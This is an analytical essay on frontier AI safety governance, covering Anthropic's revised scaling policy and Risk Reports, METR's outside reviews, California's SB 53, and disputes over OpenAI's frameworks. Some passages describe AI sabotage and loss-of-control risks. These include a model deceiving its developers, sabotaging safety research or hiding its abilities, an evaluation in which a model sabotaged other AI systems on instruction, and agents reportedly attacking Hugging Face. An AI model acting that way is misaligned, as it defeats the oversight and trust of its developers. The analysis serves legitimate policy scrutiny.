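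The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for narrowing the standard. The bioweapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and only a few employees could carry out a theft. This is a fair argument about bioweapons, but when a company narrows a standard eight days before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has corrected a mistake or relaxed the standard to make it easier to meet.

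Karnofsky believes that Anthropic probably met the narrower reading of the standard even without the limits on outgoing data, and that meeting the wider reading in the time available was unrealistic. If he is right, the narrower reading required very little extra work.

### When the safeguards are out of reach

Karnofsky's main complaint concerns the level after ASL-3. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed to protect its weights from state-backed thieves by the time its models could dramatically speed up AI research. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. RAND, a research institute, wrote that SL5, the top level of its widely used five-level scale for model-weight security, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights well enough in time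 except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by slowing it almost as much. He thought that if Anthropic did this alone, it would only encourage less careful competitors.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have had severe consequences for Anthropic. Karnofsky describes great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it.

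When declaring a threshold crossed is expensive, a company can shift effort from building safeguards to arguing that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that it will have to declare a threshold crossed this year. If its safeguards aren't ready by then, it must pause, at a cost of $1 billion. It can spend $20 million either on building safeguards or on analysis supporting the view that the model falls short of the threshold, which would cut the chance of a declaration to 40%.

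| How the company spends $20 million | Expected saving if the safeguards are within reach | Expected saving if they are nearly out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards | 50% chance of being ready: 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000m = $300m | 2% chance of being ready: 0.6 × 0.02 × $1,000m = $12m |
| Arguing that the model falls short | 0.2 × $1,000m = $200m | 0.2 × $1,000m = $200m |

The company does better to build the safeguards when they are within reach, but when they are not, building them saves less than it costs, while arguing saves ten times its cost. A harsher penalty doesn't change this. If the pause cost $5 billion, every saving in the table would be five times as large, and arguing would still be the better choice in the last column. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since analysts may just look harder for flaws in a test that suggests the model is dangerous than in one that suggests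 it is harmless.

If an outside body made the decision, the arguments would be less effective, but the company would still be unable to put the safeguards in place. It would then face an expected loss of about $600 million and might prefer to rewrite its promise. This resembles Wijen's trade-off, in which a stricter rule can undermine its own goal.

Anthropic's announcements fit part of this account. The old policy had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published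 a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so the finding did not spare it much work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In its introduction, Anthropic describes a collective action problem: the danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the current version of both.

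| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
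| AI has enough access and ability to sabotage, for example, an AI company's own research | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work, alignment tests and attacks on its own safeguards | Protection against the strongest states and against insiders, up to the company's own chief executive |

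As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it changed what it will do as models improve. The old policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's own plan is voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The plan's most definite commitments are procedural. Anthropic must keep a channel through which staff can report breaches, with at least one recipient who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. It must also commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but not on whether they improved safety.

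The policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic is about to build a model that would cross the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there are such competitors, but Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. A company rarely knows that much about its rivals' secret work, and Karnofsky himself expects these clauses to have little effect.

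### Goals in place of a pause

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the implied pause. The roadmap lists goals the company considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky based this approach on the contrast between the jailbreak work, which was hard but possible, and ASL-4, for which his colleagues had no realistic target. Missing a goal would embarrass the company and perhaps count against the staff responsible, but it would not delay a release.

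The goals vary widely in how easily Anthropic could meet them. One was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and less than six weeks after version 3.0 the company reported that it had done so. Launching a project doesn't make anyone safer until the project produces results, but Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the projects.

Another of Anthropic's goals was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. This goal was much harder to meet in name only, because Anthropic had to compete with hundreds of people who were paid for finding jailbreaks. However,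 the company wrote the comparison itself, and it could make the competition easier by offering smaller bounties.

### Risk Reports and who reviews them

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company estimates in each report how much risk remains after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic can admit to a high risk without having to pause, which Karnofsky expects to make the reports more honest.

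Outside review is compulsory only when the report both covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers of the public version cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. Karnofsky defends the narrow requirement by arguing that such reviews are untested, and that a reviewer can publicly criticise the company over secrets that the company can't discuss in reply.

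Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who must not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice, and it can request a review itself. This is better than the old system in Gujarat, where the plant alone chose its auditor, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the trust had not requested a review when the second Risk Report appeared in August.

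In early December, Anthropic's policy page still listed Version 3.4, from July, as in force. It requires the company to disclose every redaction, but it also lowers the requirement for sharing the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

The threshold for automated research has changed the most. Version 3.1 clarified that AI has to double the rate at which AI abilities improve, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that offsetting a slowdown from other causes is not enough. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then account for half of all progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic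 wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and actual progress is easier to measure than the progress that would have happened without AI. But the company may also cross the threshold later because of this change.

### Can a company bind itself?

Critics of version 3.0 mainly objected that the old promise had only ever constrained Anthropic through its leaders' own judgement, since the company could rewrite the rule whenever they thought a pause would be unwise. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had relied on it when choosing where to work. If the promise depended on what competitors did, critics argued, Anthropic could have said so prominently instead of in a footnote. They also noted that the company changed the rule as its models were approaching the thresholds, when keeping the promise would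 finally have required a sacrifice.

Karnofsky replies that he wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never the main aim. An earlier essay of his partly supports both sides, since it described companies delaying AI development if they needed more time for safeguards but also suggested escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

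He also rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy at will, because he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. He argues that a rigid promise about a poorly understood technology can force a conscientious company to do the wrong thing, while a company that doesn't care about safety will drop the promise as soon as it hurts the company.

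He also doesn't think that a pause would necessarily alarm governments. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the bioweapons risk was low. Nine months later, after much research, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. This is a serious problem for any threshold that triggers when a company can no longer rule out danger, although many safety rules for aircraft and medicines put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

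A year of internal argument constrains Anthropic somewhat, but later revisions have clearly been quicker, since it changed the automated-research threshold in February, April and July of 2026. Karnofsky's reply explains why a careful company might need to revise a promise, but it does less to help outsiders recognise a careful company. In the cost model, a public promise increases the penalty for neglecting a danger by at most the cost of rewriting the promise.

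Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little to overall risk even when it was adding a lot. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw dropping the promise as a smaller loss than other critics did.

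They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They would have liked more commitments that do not depend on what rivals do, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Either would burden Anthropic far less than a pause, and an outside auditor with access to the board's records could check the second.

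### What the reports and reviews have shown

METR has done most of the outside reviewing, and it did so before any review was required. It examined a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, under the old policy. The first full Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the danger from automated research as very low. After seeing unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating, a kind of challenge the Nimrod safety case never received. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed.

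The second report, in August, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's risk rating for misaligned AI rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research was also "low", but with less confidence, because the company's best tests could no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

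The terms of the reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens a review, since readers would not normally hear about a review that the company had blocked.

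METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

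Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions existed. It therefore had the independence that Gujarat's auditors lacked, but hardly anyone can repeat its measurements.

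### Crossing the threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

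The old policy would have responded to the same finding by requiring protection against state-backed thieves or a pause, but the new one required neither, as the critics had feared. However, Anthropic announced the crossing on the basis of a forecast, before it believed that any released model had crossed the threshold. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies assess themselves more candidly when the answer has milder consequences for them. Anthropic may also have been candid because METR had just published an estimate that would have made a denial awkward, or because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can expect lawsuits.

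Anthropic's declaration that the threshold has been met may not have made outside review compulsory. The policy requires outside review only of reports on a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic made the declaration without identifying such a model. It has continued to use outside evaluators, but a policy that is supposed to bind the company should make clear whether they are required.

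At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, a step its policy no longer seemed to promise. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down and proposes laws that would limit the speed of the whole industry.

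Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause for long because of a policy like this one. The November pause is new and may be short, so it does not refute him, but it does show that a company can take a costly substantive measure without a standing promise to do so. Without such a promise, however, Anthropic is also free to end the pause, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether it has ended too soon.

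### Other companies' promises about model weights

Anthropic's policy has had far more scrutiny than most voluntary promises. Sixteen companies made eight commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

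The companies scored lowest, an average of 17%, on their promise to protect unreleased model weights, which included safeguards against insiders. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These figures measure only what companies disclosed publicly. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would score zero, while one with mediocre security and an informative web page might do well. The 11 companies may therefore have protected their weights, but there was no public evidence of whether they had kept their promise.

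A company could test its security and publish the result without details that might help a thief. It could hire an outside team to try to steal a dummy file as large as its best model's weights, once from outside the company and once with a senior engineer's access, and report whether the team succeeded and how long it took. The company would have to pay for the team and repeat the exercise as its systems changed, but this would still cost far less than security at RAND's highest levels. It would also have to state which insiders it had tested against, the point on which Anthropic's staff had disagreed.

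## California's SB 53 and the rules AI companies write for themselves

California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did not prevent the change. A company may change its framework whenever it likes, and Anthropic had in any case written a separate document to comply with the law. SB 53 also lets companies decide nearly all of what their frameworks contain, so a company can reduce its obligations under the law by promising less.

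### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with over $500 million in revenue the year before.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must cover. Four concern the main decisions about a model: the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the review of both before the company releases the model or uses it extensively itself, and the risks of that internal use. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents, how the company draws on existing standards, when it updates the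 framework, and how it makes sure staff follow it.

As in Illinois, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each of these topics. A developer that never uses outside assessors could apparently cover that topic by saying that it doesn't.

The developer must then comply with its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

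A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that breaks its own rule by an honest mistake has still broken the law.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to the $1 million cap. Only companies with over $500 million in revenue the previous year can be fined, so a maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

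### Why vague promises are safer

Suppose two careful companies run the same safety test before every release and normally hold back any model that scores above 5%. One company writes the 5% limit into its framework. The other writes that it will "consider test results as appropriate". Each then releases a model that scored 6%, because its experts have good reason to think the test was faulty. The companies have behaved identically, but only the first has broken the law, so its lawyers will probably suggest removing the 5% limit from its framework.

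The first company could instead have changed its framework before the release. The statute seems to let it publish the change up to 30 days after making it, so the model could be on sale before the change is public. The company could not hide the change completely, because the report it publishes with the model has to summarise what it did to fulfil its framework.

Higher fines would not solve this problem. In the cost model, a higher penalty pushes a company towards building the safeguard, but a company that writes its own rule can respond by making the rule vaguer. Raising the cap from $1 million to $100 million would make the 5% limit much riskier for a company to publish, while "as appropriate" would be no riskier than before. SB 53 adds a legal risk to precise promises without adding a reward, though they may still be worth making if customers or recruits value them, and companies made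 some before any law existed.

Vague wording can leave a company room to decide when its commitments apply, as a Google release shows. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that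 model.

Google decides what "material" means in its own framework, though most people would apply the word to a rise from 31% to 85%. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because each company helps to decide when it must disclose. A large developer needs a new transparency report when it has "substantially modified" a model, and its framework must explain how it decides whether a change is substantial.

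### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

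OpenAI had anticipated the objection. Near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could "give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could work this way.

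The idea behind this reading is sensible. A model that can break into a computer but cannot follow a plan for long would struggle to sabotage a company's research or smuggle out its own weights. OpenAI also had some protection, since it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months and had seen signs that this one had little tendency to misbehave.

But OpenAI also wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It also lacked definitive proof that the model had High cyber capability, but gave it that rating as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, it instead took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Caution about hacking mainly required safeguards that OpenAI had ready for the launch, while the same caution about autonomy would have required some that it did not have.

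Some of the evidence in the card also suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex might have the autonomy OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The evaluation company Apollo Research instructed the model to sabotage other AI systems in simple simulations and gave it a near-perfect score, but found that it rarely deceived anyone of its own accord. This evidence doesn't prove that the model had such autonomy, which is difficult to settle without a definition or a test.

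Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is the strongest criticism, because it holds even if OpenAI is telling the truth about what it meant. Amending the framework would have taken little effort, but it would have drawn attention to the change.

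OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

In court, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required and that OpenAI had not done it. The second part might be fairly easy, because OpenAI conceded in the card that its monitoring reviewed a model's actions only afterwards and would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use. The first part would be harder to prove. SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, so a judge might do the same with an unclear framework. That would discourage ambiguity,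 but companies could respond with clear wording that commits them to nothing, such as "we may apply additional safeguards".

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework's central promise, which is to assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI will assign the model a tier from one to three for each of these four risks, with different safeguards at each tier.

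OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a risk tier. On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. It stressed the missing loss-of-control assessments because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity. A spokesperson called that framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer one explains how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

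This reply treats the Frontier Governance Framework as a guide to work that OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework. That could be a fair defence for the cyber and weapons categories if the two frameworks' ratings correspond. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it conducts under its framework and of their results. So OpenAI seems either to have broken its framework by not assigning the tiers or to have left required results out of its summary. A court might still accept the Preparedness ratings as a sufficient summary, and there is little precedent.

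The September accusation is much easier to check than the February one. Anybody can search a system card for a tier from one to three, while hardly anyone outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have been less exposed to the September accusation if it had promised only to "consider" the four risks. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had called the law's demands a low floor, since a company can adopt any plan it likes and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

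### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The table compares the two, using Anthropic's announcement of the framework, the July 2026 version of the policy, and Gallagher's criticism.

| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
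|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Included | No separate threshold |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Included | Sabotage threshold, with public reports on the risk |
| Automated AI research | Not among the risks Anthropic lists | Separate threshold |
| Safeguards | Tiers of risk and an "approach to mitigations"; no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with further plans at higher thresholds |

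Anthropic said it has two documents because it wants the voluntary policy to express what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the current version of that policy, it adds that it wants to focus on the risks it considers most important instead of covering every legal obligation. The two documents also use "catastrophic" differently. In the voluntary policy, the word refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while under SB 53 an incident that seriously injures 51 people is enough.

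These differences explain why Anthropic needed to write something extra for California, and the compliance framework does cover some risks that the voluntary policy does not. But Anthropic could have filed both documents, so the differences don't explain why it left the voluntary policy's more detailed promises out of the binding one. Gallagher sees the arrangement as a way to minimise commitments, and expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance because the framework is so easy to follow. She works for the organisation that brought the complaints against OpenAI, so a less critical reader might judge the framework more favourably.

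Filing the voluntary policy would not have preserved the promise to pause, because Anthropic could have changed a binding framework in February 2026 by publishing the new version and its reasons. It published both anyway when it changed the voluntary policy. In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". The law does roughly that for promises in a compliance framework, but companies can still abandon them openly. The separation between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework matters more when a company breaks a promise that is still in its policy, since a breach of the voluntary policy alone is probably legal.

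The law still applies to the voluntary policy in part. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely announced that it had kept its ASL-3 protections in place, it could face a penalty even though the promise to keep them appears in a voluntary document. The attorney general might also argue that the policy is a "frontier AI framework", which the statute defines by what a document does, regardless of its title. Anthropic's separate definition of catastrophic risk would help its lawyers resist that argument.

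### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Before SB 53 took effect, it was already clear that the frameworks commit companies to little. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with a supporting quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement.

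Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of an imaginary company that adopts the best practices found among the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
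| Measuring risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 28% |

The largest gap is in governance, where a company can copy established practice from other industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic had documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Appointing an executive and an audit team would cost a large AI company far less than delaying a model, so technical difficulty does not explain why so few had promised to do so.

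Measuring risk is different because no company has a solution for the others to copy. Even the best practices scored only 28%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards.

Several companies also measured their risk against their competitors' risk. If every company promises to be no more dangerous than the others, they can all become more dangerous together without breaking that promise. Most also left themselves discretion by using phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as serious as pausing development.

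These scores don't measure how dangerous the companies are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was in the text, not how good it was or whether the companies kept it, and that scoring involved judgement. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their benchmark largely from earlier work by some of them, so other assessors might weigh the criteria differently. They also concede that low scores are natural in a field much younger than aviation.

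The assessment is itself a standard that a company could satisfy with little effort. Copying the best clause on every subject would raise a typical framework's score from 18% to 51% in an afternoon. Under SB 53, though, a company that copied a clause into its framework would have to follow it. The law may therefore make future scores more meaningful, but also lower if companies remove commitments they are not sure they can keep.

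### A threshold based on computation

Like the Illinois act, SB 53 uses a model's training computation as a stand-in for how dangerous the model could be. A developer that trains more efficiently can therefore build a very capable model that stays below the threshold.

The law still covers that developer as a company if it has trained another model above the threshold. But the most important duties concern *frontier models*, the models that are themselves above the threshold. A company has to apply its binding framework to its frontier models and publish a transparency report when it releases one. The duty to report safety incidents also covers only these models. AGORA's text only "encourages" developers to report incidents with smaller ones. SB 53 therefore does not require a risk summary for a new model just below the threshold, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes system cards for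 its new models anyway, but another company could decide not to.

The statute counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ calculations for its first training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and be covered. The statute does not mention computation used to generate training data or to train a larger model that is then used to train a smaller one, so it is unclear whether these count. A developer might therefore train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell a smaller one that has learned most of its abilities. The statute would still cover the large model, but it might not cover the one that customers use.

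The transparency report has to give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much computation was used to train it, so outsiders have to estimate that amount. If their estimate is too high, they may believe the law covers a model when it doesn't. In a case like the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI, the attorney general would first have to establish that each model's training computation was above the law's threshold.

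Increasingly capable models are likely to fit under the threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives an example of a normal year in which better algorithms alone bring a threefold gain. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. This could happen even if companies aren't trying to avoid the law, because training an equally good model with less computation saves them money. But they may spend the savings on larger models, which would keep their best ones above the threshold.

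California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would have to make any change.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help for a while, but SB 53's whistleblower rules offer a more lasting solution. They apply to frontier developers but cover the danger from any of their general-purpose models, whatever its size. Extending the law's other duties in the same way would cover a company's best model even if it was trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold. Developers would have to write more reports, including some for small and harmless models, though those could be very short. The law would still not cover a new company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶, so it would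 also need a test based on what models can do or how much a developer spends.

### The case for flexible rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, sees the law's lack of detailed requirements as a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should take the lead. The history of xAI's limit on lying supports him. If California had copied that limit into SB 53 in September 2025, it would have written into law a weak test that the company replaced within a year.

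Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report by thirteen writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a more developed case. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a way to learn in the meantime. Companies choose their own methods and disclose evidence about them, government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and calls on California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and Ball was an adviser.)

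The argument is persuasive about methods, since nobody in 2025 could have listed the right tests for the models of late 2026. But legislators can require a company to be specific without telling it what to choose. They could require each company to state in its framework, for every threshold, what result would count as crossing it, what the company would then do, and who could overrule that decision. Companies could still change their answers, as long as they published the change before acting on it.

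The plan to learn from companies also depends on their frameworks being specific. If a framework predicts that a safeguard will stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model and it stops 60%, legislators learn that the safeguard worked less well than the company expected. A company that promises to act "as appropriate" and then reports that it did gives them no such information. Vague frameworks can therefore undermine the main benefit that supporters expect from flexible ones.

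The evidence from SB 53 so far is mostly about the law itself. The two OpenAI disputes showed that a company can disagree with its critics about what its own framework means, and that it can publish a promise and apparently leave it unfulfilled for months. The Midas Project found both problems by reading public documents. Government verification is less developed, because SB 53 does not require an audit or give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer's models.

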